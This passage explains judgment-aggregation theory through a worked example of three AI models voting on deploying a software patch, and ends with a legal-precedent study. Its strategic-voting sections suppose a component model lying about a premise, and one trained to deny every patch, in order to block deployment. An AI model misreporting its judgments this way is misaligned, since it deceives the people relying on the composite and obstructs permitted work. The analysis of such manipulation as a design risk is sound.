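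### Judgments with many possible values

These theorems concern yes-or-no judgments, while AI components often return numbers. In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List proved a theorem for questions with any set of possible answers, including quantities, grades and probabilities. It has six conditions:

- Universality: the rule accepts every profile of consistent individual judgments.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are consistent.
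- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- Pairwise neutrality: suppose the group splits into two camps, each united behind one complete set of answers. If a camp wins with one set, it would also win if the two camps traded sets.
- Issuewise independence: the group's answer to a question depends only on members' answers to that question.
- Reinforcement monotonicity: if a member switches to the group's current set of answers, the group's answers stay the same.

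No rule satisfies all six if the problem is non-simple. A problem with many-valued judgments is non-simple if some combination of answers to three or more questions is impossible but becomes possible when any one of the answers is dropped. In the economic forecasts from the previous section, for example, output of €106,000 per worker, 26 million workers and a GDP of €2,900 billion cannot all be right, but any two of them can be. The theorem covers many cases in which one quantity depends on two or more others.

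The median violates only collective rationality. Averaging violates it too in the GDP case, and also violates reinforcement monotonicity. If four members estimate 10, 10, 20 and 20, the average is 15, but it rises to 16.25 if one member moves from 10 to 15. A dictatorship violates anonymity. Adopting whichever complete set of estimates the most members submit violates issuewise independence.

Dietrich and List justify issuewise independence, which looks like the easiest condition to give up, as a protection against manipulation. They ask why a group's view on GDP should ignore what members think about productivity and employment, and answer that without independence, a member can sometimes move the group's answer to one question towards their own view by misreporting their view on another. If the company derived the deployment decision from the majority judgments on P and Q, Model B, which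 accepts P but opposes deployment, could block the patch by falsely denying P. Dietrich and List also prove that, for a non-simple problem, no rule that satisfies universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality can rule out all such manipulation. Manipulation matters more for composites whose components may have been tampered with, or trained towards different ends, than for three honest copies of one model.

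### Guarantees and frequencies

Under these impossibility theorems, a rule fails if it goes wrong for even one profile, however rare. Majority voting on the patch agenda fails because of 6 of the 64 profiles. The theorems don't imply that a contradiction is likely on the next patch, and they are consistent with a composite voting on thousands of patches without ever contradicting itself.

Under favourable assumptions, the probability that a group's median answers are inconsistent falls to zero as the group grows. In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List consider members who judge independently, are equally reliable, and on every question have a better than even chance of not guessing too high and a better than even chance of not guessing too low. The median answers then converge on the truth, which is consistent. For yes-or-no questions, the median is the majority judgment.

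"Every question" includes the conclusion, so for a patch that passes both tests, accuracy slightly better than chance on each test is not enough. The 71% threshold from the previous section applies again. Dietrich and List call their assumptions very unrealistic, because members share evidence and some situations mislead nearly everyone. Language models make overlapping errors, which suggests that the assumptions are unrealistic for them too.

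The theorems also don't settle which condition a group should give up. They don't rule out coherent group judgments, since several of the rules above always produce them. Dietrich and List think such results are valuable mainly because they show what a designer has to relax. The condition to give up may differ between a court and a composite, because a court can hardly give one judge all the power, while a company may have good reason to trust one model over two weaker ones.

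Finally, the theorems apply only where there is a profile to aggregate. If the three models discuss the patch before they vote, the theorems apply to the judgments they hold after the discussion, which may already have removed the disagreement. In the orchestrator-and-workers design, B and C each test only one premise, so neither judges the whole agenda. The orchestrator can combine their two reports without contradiction, but it then relies on a single model for each test.

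## Procedures that keep group judgments consistent

To keep its judgments consistent, a group has to drop at least one of the conditions in the impossibility theorems. In the patch case, model A accepts both that the patch fixes the flaw (P) and that it breaks nothing else (Q), B accepts only P, and C accepts only Q. Majorities therefore accept P and Q but reject deployment. List and Pettit sorted the possible responses by the condition each one drops, and dismissed two of them. A group could tolerate the contradiction or refuse to draw the conclusions that follow from its judgments, but its judgments could not guide action in either case. The other procedures avoid the contradiction, though some lead to deployment and others do not.

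### Deciding some questions first

Premise-based voting gives up independence. The models vote only on P and Q, and the orchestration derives the deployment decision from the results. A majority accepts each premise, so the composite deploys the patch, although B and C both judge that it should not.

According to List's review, this procedure is always consistent if the premises are logically independent, meaning any combination of answers to them is possible. It is also complete if the answers to the premises settle every other question. P and Q meet both requirements. Adding "the patch passes both tests" to the premises would bring back the contradiction.

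Conclusion-based voting gives up completeness instead. The models vote only on whether to deploy the patch, so the composite holds it back but cannot tell a developer which test the patch failed.

Premise-based voting is a special case of what List calls a sequential priority rule. Under such a rule, the group takes the questions in a fixed order and adopts the majority view on each, unless its earlier judgments imply the opposite view, which it then adopts instead. In the patch case, the six possible orders produce three different results.

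| Order of questions | P | Q | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, deploy; or Q, P, deploy | yes | yes | yes |
| P, deploy, Q; or deploy, P, Q | yes | no | no |
| Q, deploy, P; or deploy, Q, P | no | yes | no |

The composite's judgment on the last question always goes against the majority. Whatever the order, the composite ends up with the same judgments as one of the models on every question, so anyone who controls the order can choose which model that is. List thinks a fixed order can be justified when questions differ in status, as constitutional questions do from ordinary legislation. That justification doesn't apply to an order that depends on which test finishes first.

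### Choosing among whole judgment sets

Other rules give up independence without ranking the questions. A distance-based rule takes each judgment set that follows the policy, counts how many of its answers differ from each member's, and adds up the counts. The group adopts the set with the lowest total.

| Candidate set (P, Q, deploy) | Differences from A | From B | From C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
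| yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| no, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The result is a three-way tie, so the composite needs a tie-breaking rule. In larger groups, the distance-based rule resolves this kind of conflict by overruling the narrowest majority. Suppose three of seven models share A's judgment set, two share B's and two share C's. P and Q each pass by five votes to two, while deployment fails by four to three. Under the rule, the four-to-three vote is overruled and the composite deploys the patch.

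Another option is to adopt the judgment set that the most members hold, which Dietrich and List call the global plurality rule. This rule can't resolve the conflict among three models, because the conflict arises only when all three hold different sets, so each set has one supporter. The rule also ties in 18 profiles where majority voting would work. With the seven models above, it deploys the patch based on three votes. Its results become more arbitrary as the agenda grows. Ten independent tests allow 1,024 different judgment sets, so a small group may not contain two members with the same one.

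### Giving some members more power

A composite that always copies one model gives up anonymity, but it is consistent whenever that model is. It would deploy the patch if it copied A and hold it back if it copied B or C. List and Pettit think it is more realistic for one member to decide only when the majority judgments are inconsistent, with the others able to appeal. They compare this to a company's directors, who have implicit authority to keep its positions coherent but can face a shareholder revolt. If A had this power, majority voting would settle 58 of the 64 possible profiles and A would settle the other six.

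Members can also decide different questions. In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit describe a distributed version of premise-based voting, in which specialists each judge one premise and the group derives the conclusion. This procedure violates anonymity as well as independence, but no member needs to understand the whole problem. It resembles the division of work between an orchestrator and its workers.

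The result depends on which model judges which premise. If B judges P and C judges Q, both answer yes and the composite deploys the patch. If B judges Q and C judges P, both answer no. The composite then holds the patch back and records that the patch fails both tests, although two of the three models accept each premise.

Specialists can also contradict one another if they decide logically connected questions. If A decided P, C decided Q and B decided whether to deploy, the composite would accept both premises and still refuse to deploy. In *Judgment aggregation*, List (2012) mentions impossibility results about deferring to experts in this way. The distributed procedure avoids the problem by giving specialists only the premises, which are independent of one another.

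### Limiting disagreement

Majority voting yields consistent group judgments if certain profiles never occur, but assuming this gives up universal domain. List (2002) defined one such restriction, unidimensional alignment, in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*. A profile is aligned if the members can be arranged in one line so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. If the number of members is odd, the middle member is in the majority on every proposition, so the group adopts that member's judgment set, which is consistent.

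Suppose the models differ only in how strict they are, so that A accepts both P and Q, B accepts only P, and C accepts neither. The order A, B, C is then a suitable line, and the majority judgments match B's. No such line exists for the original patch case, where C alone rejects P, B alone rejects Q, and A alone accepts deployment. A model that is alone on some question must be at one end of the line, and only two of the three models can be.

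List also proved that on aligned profiles, majority voting is the only anonymous and systematic rule whose judgments are consistent, deductively closed and complete except where votes tie. Alignment is sufficient but not necessary for consistency. On the patch agenda, majority judgments in a group of any size can conflict only if at least one member accepts both premises, one accepts only P and one accepts only Q.

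Dietrich and List give a similar condition for numerical estimates. If a single ordering of the forecasters puts their estimates of every quantity from lowest to highest, the same forecaster is in the middle on every quantity. The group's median estimates are then that forecaster's estimates, so they are consistent with one another. The economic forecasts discussed earlier do not meet this condition because the expert with the highest estimate of output per worker has the lowest estimate of the workforce.

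This condition is hard to ensure. Discussion may bring members' views closer to a single line, but List and Pettit leave open whether it does. An engineer cannot know which disagreements future patches will cause, so a composite that relies on alignment still needs a second procedure for unaligned profiles.

### Leaving questions open

A group can also give up completeness by accepting a proposition only if a large majority supports it. The required share depends on k, the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda, meaning a set of propositions that clash only when all of them are present. The group's judgments are certain to be consistent if the threshold exceeds

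(k − 1)/k.

To see why, suppose the group accepted all k propositions in such a set. Fewer than 1/k of the members would reject any given proposition, so even if no member rejected more than one, the members who rejected at least one would make up less than the whole group. At least one member would therefore accept all k propositions, which is impossible because each member's judgments are consistent.

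On the patch agenda, the largest such set contains P, Q and "do not deploy", so k is 3 and a proposition needs more than two thirds of the votes. Two votes out of three is exactly two thirds, so three models must be unanimous. In the patch case, the models are not unanimous on any proposition, so the composite leaves all three questions open. If all 64 profiles are equally likely, the composite has a 36 in 64 chance, or about 56%, of reaching no judgment on deployment.

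The threshold rises with the number of tests. A policy with ten tests has k = 11, so any group of up to eleven models would need unanimity. List and Pettit's original formula counted every proposition on the agenda, which often set the threshold higher than necessary. If the group must also decide whether to keep the patch for further work, the agenda grows to four propositions, but k remains 3.

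When a large majority is required, the composite can also accept the premises but not the conclusion. Suppose that five of nine models accept both P and Q, two accept only P and two accept only Q. Each premise has seven votes, which is enough, but deployment has only five, which is not. The composite can either leave deployment open or accept it because it follows from the premises. The second option is consistent, but it gives up independence as well as completeness.

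If a procedure drops completeness and anonymity but keeps the theorems' other conditions, and the group must accept whatever follows from its judgments, the result is an oligarchy, in which the group accepts a proposition exactly when every member of a fixed subgroup accepts it. This subgroup is the smallest winning set. It exists because, as in the argument for dictatorship, the members shared by any two winning sets also form a winning set, so one winning set lies inside all the others.

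If the group has to answer every question, this smallest set can have only one member, because two members who disagreed would leave a question open. If the group may leave questions open, the set can be larger, and each of its members can block any proposition and its negation, while everyone else has no influence. If A and B were the oligarchs in the patch case, the composite would accept P, on which they agree, and leave the other two questions open regardless of C's judgments. If all members must count equally, everyone is an oligarch and the rule is again unanimity.

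The veto rule from the previous section avoids this deadlock, but only by favouring "no" on every question. If every member can veto both "yes" and "no", the group favours neither answer but may be unable to act. List suggests that the UN Security Council and the EU Council of Ministers might accept this risk.

### Letting members reconsider

All these procedures take the members' judgments as they are, but the straw-vote procedure in *Group Agency* lets members change them. The group votes on each question as it comes up and compares the result with its earlier judgments. If they conflict, the members discuss how to resolve the conflict and may reverse the new vote or revise an earlier judgment.

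Suppose the three models accept P on Monday and Q on Tuesday, then vote against deployment on Wednesday. They can restore consistency by deploying the patch, giving up P or giving up Q. If each model chooses the repair that matches its own judgments, A chooses deployment, B gives up Q and C gives up P, so no repair has a majority. The procedure works if the conflict leads one of them to recheck its judgment and change it. After learning that A and C both accept Q, B might recheck the test results and find that it misread them. B would then accept both premises, and a majority would favour deployment.

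Earlier judgments automatically prevail under a fixed order, but not under the straw-vote procedure. This procedure can produce different results from the same initial judgments, so it is not strictly an aggregation rule. Its outcome is harder to predict, but the group can correct a mistake that a fixed rule would have carried into the conclusion.

### Which procedure is more accurate

Suppose three judges are each right about each premise 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority is right about a given premise with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4%. If both premises are true, premise-based voting reaches the right decision when the majority is right about both, which has a probability of 0.784², or about 61%. Under conclusion-based voting, each judge votes for deployment only if it accepts both premises. Each does so with probability 0.7², or 49%, and a majority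 votes for deployment about 49% of the time. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

| Facts about the patch | Premise-based voting is right | Conclusion-based voting is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 61% | 49% |
| One true, one false | 83% | 89% |
| Both false | 95% | 98% |

The two procedures differ only when the discursive dilemma occurs, in which case premise-based voting leads to deployment and conclusion-based voting does not. Premise-based voting is therefore right more often when the patch is good, and conclusion-based voting is right more often when it is bad. If P and Q are independent and each is equally likely to be true or false, both procedures are right about 81% of the time, with conclusion-based voting ahead by about a tenth of a percentage point. A company that fears a broken release more than a delay would have a reason to prefer conclusion-based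 voting.

Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, found that premise-based voting is clearly better when the group has to be right about the premises as well as the conclusion. When only the conclusion has to be right, they found that conclusion-based voting is sometimes more reliable, though premise-based voting usually remains ahead. In the example, premise-based voting gets both premises right 61% of the time, whatever the facts, while a majority of the judges hold an entirely correct set of judgments only 49% of the time. A composite that keeps records for later use therefore has more reason to vote on the premises.

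The distributed procedure is justified only if specialists are considerably more accurate than generalists. With one specialist per premise, each must be 78.4% accurate to match the three judges, who are each 70% accurate. Two specialists who were also 70% accurate would both be right only 49% of the time. Correlated errors also weaken the case for voting. If all three judges always gave the same answers, both voting procedures would correctly approve a good patch 49% of the time, the same as a single judge.

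### Larger groups and misleading evidence

When both premises are true, adding judges improves premise-based voting but not conclusion-based voting, because the judges' 70% accuracy on each premise is just below the 71% threshold described earlier. With eleven judges, premise-based voting is right about 85% of the time, compared with 47% for conclusion-based voting.

This fits Theorem 4 in Dietrich and List's 2026 paper, the result behind the earlier point that a large group's median answers converge on the truth. The theorem assumes that members are competent in every situation, even when the evidence is misleading.

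Their Theorem 5 allows for misleading evidence by treating shared influences, such as a faulty test report that every member reads, as part of the situation. Members' judgments need to be independent only once those influences are fixed. Members also need only a tendency to be competent. For a yes-or-no question, this means that an accuracy of 70%, for example, must be at least as likely as an accuracy of 30%, and the same must hold for every pair of values equally far above and below 50%.

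Suppose each model judges P correctly 70% of the time for four patches in five, but the fifth patch comes with a misleading test report that cuts this to 30%. A single model is right 62% of the time, a majority of three 67%, and a majority of eleven 75%. Adding more models brings accuracy closer to 80% but never above it, because a large group is almost certain to be wrong about the patches with misleading reports. This pattern is general (Theorem 5). Larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones, but their accuracy does not approach 100% unless members are competent in every situation. Past some point, an engineer would gain more from a second source of evidence than from another model that reads the same report.

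### Strategic voting

So far, the members have reported their judgments honestly, but some rules reward misreporting, which Dietrich and List call manipulation. Averages are easy to manipulate. If three models put the risk of a broken release at 10%, 20% and 60%, the average is 30%. The third model can raise the average to about 43% by reporting 100%, but the median stays at 20%.

According to Theorem 2, a rule that accepts every consistent profile can prevent manipulation only if it satisfies issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity. For example, a rule that violates independence on a yes-or-no question such as deployment can be manipulated. Under such a rule, there are two profiles in which each member's answer on deployment is the same but the group's answer differs. If the members' judgments change from the first profile to the second one member at a time, at some step a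 single member's changes on the other questions reverse the group's decision on deployment. That member's view on deployment stays the same, so the group agrees with it only before or only after the change. If the member's true judgments lead to the decision the member opposes, the member can get the preferred decision by reporting the other set.

Premise-based voting is open to this kind of manipulation, as when B blocks the patch by falsely denying P, but it does protect the group's judgments on the premises. Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation*, proposed requiring independence only for the premises, and showed that a premise-based procedure can meet this requirement if the premises are logically independent. When the premises are decided by majority vote, no member can bring the group's view of a premise closer to their own by lying. B's lie stops the patch but also makes the composite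 reject P, which B accepts. B therefore has a reason to lie only if it gives the decision more weight than the accuracy of the record.

Dietrich and List add that members may not know enough about one another's judgments to use such an opportunity to manipulate the result. An orchestration can make manipulation harder by keeping votes secret until all are in. Secrecy would not stop a component trained to block every patch. It could deny both premises each time without knowing the other votes, since a false "no" can never help a patch through.

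Theorem 3 is the result, mentioned in the previous section, that no fair rule that always gives complete and consistent answers can rule out manipulation on an agenda like this one. List describes the choice as one between rules that members can manipulate and degenerate rules such as dictatorship. Giving up completeness offers another way out. Nobody can gain by lying in a conclusion-based vote on a single question, or when the group accepts only what everyone accepts, but both procedures may leave questions open. (Whether the opportunity to manipulate means that members really control the group is part of the dispute over group agency.)

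### The choice of premises

Premise-based procedures also depend on which questions the group treats as premises. Dietrich and List propose taking the median for each premise and calculating the remaining quantities from those medians. In the economic forecasts, any two of the three quantities determine the third, so the group can choose its premises in three ways.

| Premises | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
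|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker and workers | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Workers and GDP | about 111,500 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Output per worker and GDP | 106,000 | about 27.4 million | 2,900 billion |

All three sets of estimates are consistent, but the first puts GDP 144 billion euros lower than the others. Dietrich and List see no difficulty where it is clear which variables depend on which, but this may not be clear in a complex system such as the economy or the climate.

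Members may also disagree about which propositions are the premises, since, as List and Pettit point out, one person's premise can be another's conclusion. Under the company's policy, the two tests are the reasons for or against deployment. But a model with evidence that a trial release crashed may be more confident that the company should not deploy the patch than about what went wrong, and may reason from that conclusion back to the tests.

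Even the wording of the premises can change the result. Dietrich uses the term "logical agenda manipulation" for replacing an agenda with a logically equivalent one in order to change a decision. In the patch case, someone could replace Q with the question of whether the patch gets the same result on both tests. Together, P and the new question settle everything that P and Q settled. Only A answers yes to the new question, so majorities judge that the patch fixes the flaw and that the two results differ. These judgments imply that the patch breaks something else, so the composite now holds it back.

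Distance-based rules are also sensitive to the list of questions. If the agenda contains only P and Q, and the deployment decision follows from them, accepting both premises has a total distance of 2 and every alternative has at least 3. The three-way tie disappears and the composite deploys the patch. The global plurality rule is unaffected by this kind of rewording, because the same models still share the same overall position, but it still produces a tie in the patch case. An engineer who chooses premise-based voting can reduce the risk by fixing the premises and their wording before any model evaluates the patch.

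## Attitudes of a group that are not those of its members

When the three models vote on the premises, the composite deploys a patch that two of them would hold back, even though the decision comes entirely from their votes. List and Pettit think group agents often have judgments like this, and so argue that a group's attitudes are irreducible to its members' attitudes. Critics have disputed almost every step of the argument, partly because "irreducible" can mean several things.

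### Supervenience

Philosophers say that one set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ without some difference in the second. Temperature is an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination*. Two samples of gas can have the same temperature even if their molecules move differently, but they cannot differ in temperature if their molecules are exactly alike. No single molecule has a temperature. Supervenience is weaker than identity or definition, so one kind of fact can depend on another without a simple translation between them.

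List and Pettit (2006), in *Group agency and supervenience*, ask what a group's judgment on a proposition supervenes on. If supervenience is proposition-wise, the group's judgment on deployment cannot change unless some member's judgment on deployment changes. This is the same as the independence condition in the impossibility theorems. If supervenience is only setwise, the group's judgment on deployment can also change because a member changes its judgment on another proposition.

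Premise-based voting is setwise but not proposition-wise, as an example with two patches shows. P is again "the patch fixes the flaw", and Q is "the patch breaks nothing else".

| | First patch: P | Q | Deploy | Second patch: P | Q | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Model B | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Model C | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
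| Composite | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

Each model has the same view on deployment both times, but the composite deploys the first patch and holds back the second. The only difference is C's reason for opposing deployment.

Such cases are fairly rare. In 37 of the 64 possible profiles, the models' views on deployment determine the composite's decision. In the other 27, exactly one model favours deployment, and the composite deploys the patch in six of them. The composite therefore agrees with the majority on deployment in 58 of the 64 profiles. Proposition-wise supervenience still fails, because a single pair of profiles like the one in the table is enough to refute it.

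No impossibility theorem applies to setwise supervenience. Ross (2006), in *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality*, attributes this to the formal analogy between proposition-wise supervenience and the conditions behind Arrow's theorem. An engineer who can use members' whole judgment sets can assign a consistent result to every profile. Ross also sees empirical reasons to doubt that the rationality of a group's beliefs supervenes, even setwise, on the rationality of its members.

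Some procedures do not satisfy even setwise supervenience if only the members' initial judgments count. If a composite breaks the three-way tie under the distance-based rule by drawing a random number, the same three judgment sets can lead to different decisions. This can also happen under the straw-vote procedure, because members may revise their judgments. List and Pettit write of supervenience on members' "contributions", a term broad enough to include those revisions but not the random number.

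### Three claims about irreducibility

Someone who calls a group attitude irreducible may mean that no member holds it, that it is not a function of the members' attitudes to the same proposition, or that observers need to mention it to explain what the group does. Four cases show that one of these claims can be true while another is false.

| | No member holds the attitude | It is not a function of members' attitudes to the same proposition | Observers need it to explain what the group does |
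|---|---|---|---|
| Model A decides everything | false | false | false |
| The group acts only when all members agree | false | false | false for a single decision |
| Premise-based voting on the patch | false | true | disputed |
| Workplace case, with a vote on each reason | true | true | disputed |

If model A is a dictator, its own judgments are enough to explain whatever the composite does. If a group acts only when all its members agree, each member's support explains the action. The group may still be an agent for other reasons, such as having plans that outlast a change of members. Agreement on one occasion doesn't show which rule the group follows, because three models that all want to deploy a patch would produce the same result under premise-based voting as under a requirement of unanimity.

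In the patch case, A shares the composite's judgment in favour of deployment. In the employees' decision about their pay rise, however, separate votes on the reasons would commit them to a sacrifice that all three oppose.

If a majority accepts each of two premises, at least one member accepts both, and therefore the conclusion, because any two majorities of the same group overlap. With three premises, there may be no member who accepts them all. In a group with an odd number of members, n, each premise can pass despite (n − 1)/2 rejections, so three premises can pass despite 3(n − 1)/2 rejections in total. When n is three or more, that total is at least n, which is enough for every member to reject one premise and therefore oppose the conclusion.

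A group can also have an attitude that no member holds simply because it averages its members' attitudes. When a composite averages its models' estimates of a risk, the result may differ from every model's estimate, but anyone can calculate it from those estimates. The fact that none of the models shares a composite's view is therefore weak evidence that the composite has attitudes of its own.

Whether observers need to attribute attitudes to the group is harder to settle. Someone who knows the models' complete judgment sets and the voting rule can predict the composite's decision without attributing any judgment to it, but knowing only each model's view on deployment is not always enough. Pettit compares group attitudes with individual attitudes, which people use to predict one another even though neurons produce all their behaviour. The comparison is less convincing for three models and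 a short voting rule than for a large company, because calculating the models' decision in full takes only a few seconds. Fictionalists, who regard group agents as useful fictions, can accept that the composite's judgments depend on whole judgment sets and still deny that it really has a mind.

### The argument for irreducibility

List and Pettit's argument mainly supports the claim that a group's attitude is not a function of its members' attitudes to the same proposition. It has four steps:

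1. A group agent must be rational across connected issues.
2. No acceptable proposition-wise rule can guarantee this.
3. A group agent's judgment on a proposition must therefore depend on its members' whole judgment sets.
4. So what the members think about a proposition does not, in general, settle what the group thinks about it.

The impossibility theorems support step 2 only because it is limited to "acceptable" rules. Some proposition-wise rules do keep a group consistent. One is to copy model A, and another is to require unanimity for every answer and let the group leave questions open. List and Pettit object that a group cannot function well as an agent if it often has no view.

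The veto rule is harder to dismiss. On the patch agenda, it gives complete and consistent judgments, each based only on the models' judgments on the same proposition. A cautious company might well want such a rule. But it fails once the agenda includes whether to keep a patch for further work. The argument is therefore stronger for groups that deal with many connected questions than for a committee with one narrow task.

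The move to whole judgment sets in step 3 also assumes that group judgments depend in some way on the group's members. List and Pettit insist that they do. They reject any collective force that exists in addition to the members, and hold that a group's agency depends entirely on how its members are organised and what they do.

For this reason, their conclusion is more modest than the phrase "groups with minds of their own" suggests. They describe group attitudes as not "readily" reducible, so group attitudes might still reduce, in a more complicated way, to whole profiles of individual attitudes. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds their book philosophically interesting mainly for the tension between irreducible group agents and methodological individualism, the doctrine that explanations of the social world must refer to individuals and their properties. Setwise supervenience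 eases this tension because individuals together still determine all of the group's attitudes.

Sylvan (2012), in *How to Be a Redundant Realist*, argues that the reasoning is invalid even if group agents must often believe what few of their members believe. A group's belief might still depend on its members' attitudes to the same proposition, if those attitudes are weaker than belief. For example, judges who lose a vote may accept a ruling as the court's position without believing that it is correct. If all the judges accept it in this sense, the court's position matches an attitude that every judge has to the same ruling. Sylvan adds that the further claim, that nobody can predict facts about a group agent from facts about its members, is either false or uncontroversial.

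*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* summarises a related account by the philosopher Kirk Ludwig, in which each member intends to support an option if the majority votes for it. After the vote, those who lost also intend to go along with the result, so the members' intentions agree even though their original preferences did not.

These proposals suit committees of people better than some composites. Employees know how their company makes decisions and can choose to go along with the outcome. If an orchestration queries B and C only about the two premises and derives the deployment decision in code, neither model needs to have any attitude to the result. An engineer could ask them afterwards whether they accept it, but the patch would already be deployed. In such a composite, the members may have no weaker attitude for the group's judgment to depend on.

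### How much consistency an agent needs

To apply the impossibility theorems, List and Pettit need the procedure to guarantee consistency whatever the group's members think. This is a stronger requirement than the modest idea that agents are usually consistent.

This requirement is stronger than the standard they apply to the robot that sets objects upright, which is still an agent if its arm sometimes knocks an object to the floor. If the models judge independently, majority voting on the patch agenda produces a contradiction in about 9% of cases, and a robot that failed that often would probably still count as an agent.

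Individual people can be inconsistent too. Suppose someone accepts any claim they are at least 95% sure of, and is exactly 95% sure of each of 100 independent claims. The probability that all 100 are true is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the person accepts every claim while being almost certain that at least one is false. The author of a long book is often in this position and is still considered an agent.

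List and Pettit also have a less demanding standard. They write that people regard a group as an agent when they think "something is amiss" if its attitudes are inconsistent. By this standard, an agent can contradict itself, so long as contradictions count as faults to correct. An author who learns of a specific error will usually fix it, while a crowd of pedestrians has no reason to reconcile its members' opinions.

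Under this weaker standard, the argument still supports a limited conclusion. Suppose the composite votes by majority on everything and repairs any contradictions. If no model changes its mind, any repair that gives a complete set of judgments must overrule a majority on at least one question, so the composite's judgment on that question no longer follows from the models' views by majority vote. But if B comes to accept Q, the majority judgments become consistent and no majority has to be overruled. A group that always resolved its contradictions by changing its members' minds could be rational and still follow the majority on every proposition. Irreducibility would then depend on how often persuasion fails, which the theorems do not determine.

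### Flanagan's hidden premise

Flanagan (2017) accepts the theorems in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* but thinks List and Pettit draw the wrong lesson from them. In Flanagan's reading, the theorems show that the intentions people ascribe to groups cannot all be both rational and determined by a rule from members' attitudes. List and Pettit assume these intentions are all rational and infer that some are not determined by such a rule. That inference requires the further, unstated premise that people can identify a group's intention without deriving it from members' attitudes by a rule.

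Flanagan denies this premise because of a difference between groups and individuals. A person can say what they intend, and others can believe them without knowing anything about their brain. A prime minister's spokesman can pass on what the prime minister said in private, so the public still learns the intention from someone who knows it directly. A company's spokesman has no such source, so somebody has to look at the directors' votes and apply the rule that turns them into a company decision. If people can identify group intentions only in this way, every intention they identify is determined by a rule, so some group intentions are not fully rational.

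Flanagan thinks this is how people already treat courts. Lawyers ascribe a decision to a court even when the judges' published reasons show that majorities reject every ground for it. But if majorities prefer option x to y, y to z and z to x, people hesitate to say that the group intends any of the three. Flanagan concludes that group intentions need to meet only minimal conditions, such as not forming a cycle like this.

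Premise-based voting might seem to be a counterexample, because it is a rule that guarantees consistency when the premises are independent. Flanagan replies that its judgments are consistent but not rational, because the group never reflects on the conflict. A straw vote on how to resolve the conflict would involve reflection, but courts don't hold such votes, and a vote among three or more possible repairs could itself produce a cycle.

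Much of this disagreement comes from two uses of "reducible". For Flanagan, a group's intention is reducible if any rule derives it from members' attitudes. For List and Pettit in 2006, a judgment is not reducible in the simple sense if it depends on members' whole judgment sets, even by an exact rule. Premise-based voting on the patch is therefore reducible only in Flanagan's sense. Flanagan's objection is compatible with setwise supervenience, but it does count against the stronger statement in List and Pettit's book that, on some matters, a group's attitudes are "not a systematic function" of its members' attitudes.

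The claim about spokesmen is also open to doubt. Pettit argues that an authorised spokesperson's announcement commits the group and does more than report a private decision. Customers can learn from an announcement that a company intends to withdraw a product, without knowing how its board votes. Flanagan could reply that customers rely on a rule about who may speak for the company. But knowing whose word counts is much less than knowing how the directors' attitudes determine the decision. A composite also provides evidence other than testimony, since anyone can see that it has released a patch without seeing how its components voted.

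### Evidence from legal precedent

Lower courts have to decide what the US Supreme Court thinks even when its judges disagree about the reasons for a decision. A ruling becomes a precedent, which gives courts a reason to decide similar cases the same way, and the reasoning behind the ruling helps determine which cases count as similar. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* uses this practice to test whether judges treat the Court as a rational agent.

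The 1949 case *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* shows the problem. The US Constitution opens the federal courts to disputes between citizens of different states. Congress had extended this right to residents of the District of Columbia, which is not a state in the ordinary sense. The nine justices divided as follows.

| Justices | The District counts as a state | Congress can extend the right even if it doesn't | The law is valid |
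|---|---|---|---|
| Three | no | yes | yes |
| Two | yes | no | yes |
| Four | no | no | no |
| Majority | no (7–2) | no (6–3) | yes (5–4) |

The court upheld the law although a majority of its judges rejected each ground for doing so. Later courts could follow the ruling that District residents may sue, but it was less clear which explanation to follow.

The study compares rulings that had majority support with the premises behind them, which only a minority supported. By its reasoning, judges should give the ruling and its stated premises equal weight if they treat the Court as a rational agent, but should give the ruling more weight if they attribute to the Court only what most of its members accepted.

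The researchers began with an existing list of 146 dilemmas from 1946 to 2010, of which five had a suitable structure. They then used OpenAI's o3 model to search for others, checked its 24 candidates by hand and kept 15. Four of these were already among the five, so there were 16 cases in total. They dropped two recent ones because the database did not yet include the decisions that cited them. For the remaining 14, OpenAI's GPT-5 classified each later citation of a ruling or premise as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers ignored the neutral citations and compared average scores within each case.

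The plurality premise in the table comes from the judges who announced the decision, and the concurrence premise comes from judges who reached the same result for different reasons.

| Majority-supported ruling compared with | Scored higher | Scored lower | Tied | Median difference | Adjusted one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality premise | 9 cases | 3 cases | 2 cases | 0.034 | about 0.04 |
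| Concurrence premise | 11 cases | 2 cases | 1 case | 0.030 | about 0.02 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the ruling if there were no difference. Both comparisons favour the ruling by the usual 5% standard, but the ruling scored higher than both premises in only seven of the 14 cases. A joint test of whether it tends to score higher than both gave a p-value of 0.07, or 0.21 with ties counted against the ruling.

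The differences are also small. If a positive citation counts as 1 and a negative one as −1, a difference of 0.034 means the share of positive citations is only 1.7 percentage points higher. In *Shady Grove v. Allstate*, one of the exceptions, the plurality premise scored 0.2 higher than the ruling, a larger gap than any in the other direction for that comparison.

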